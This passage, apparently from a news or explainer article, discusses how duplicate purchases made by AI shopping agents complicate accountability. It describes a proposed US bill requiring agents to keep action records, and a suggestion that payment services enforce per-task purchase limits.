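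A duplicate could cause the same difficulty. If the purchase request were delivered twice, the provider's log would show one purchase and the retailer's would show two valid orders. The user could probably prove that they wanted one shirt, but not which company caused the second order.

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the federal standards agency to identify or develop standards for proving that a user authorized an agent. According to Luitel, it would not expressly require records that link the companies involved. These provisions could help show what happened, but they don't determine who pays for a duplicate purchase.

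Luitel also suggests checking each action against limits set for the task. If the user authorised one purchase, a payment service that enforced that limit could refuse a second order even if it carried a new key. The service would have to count the first purchase before accepting another. It would also have to recognise a retry of the first purchase so it could return the original result instead of a refusal.
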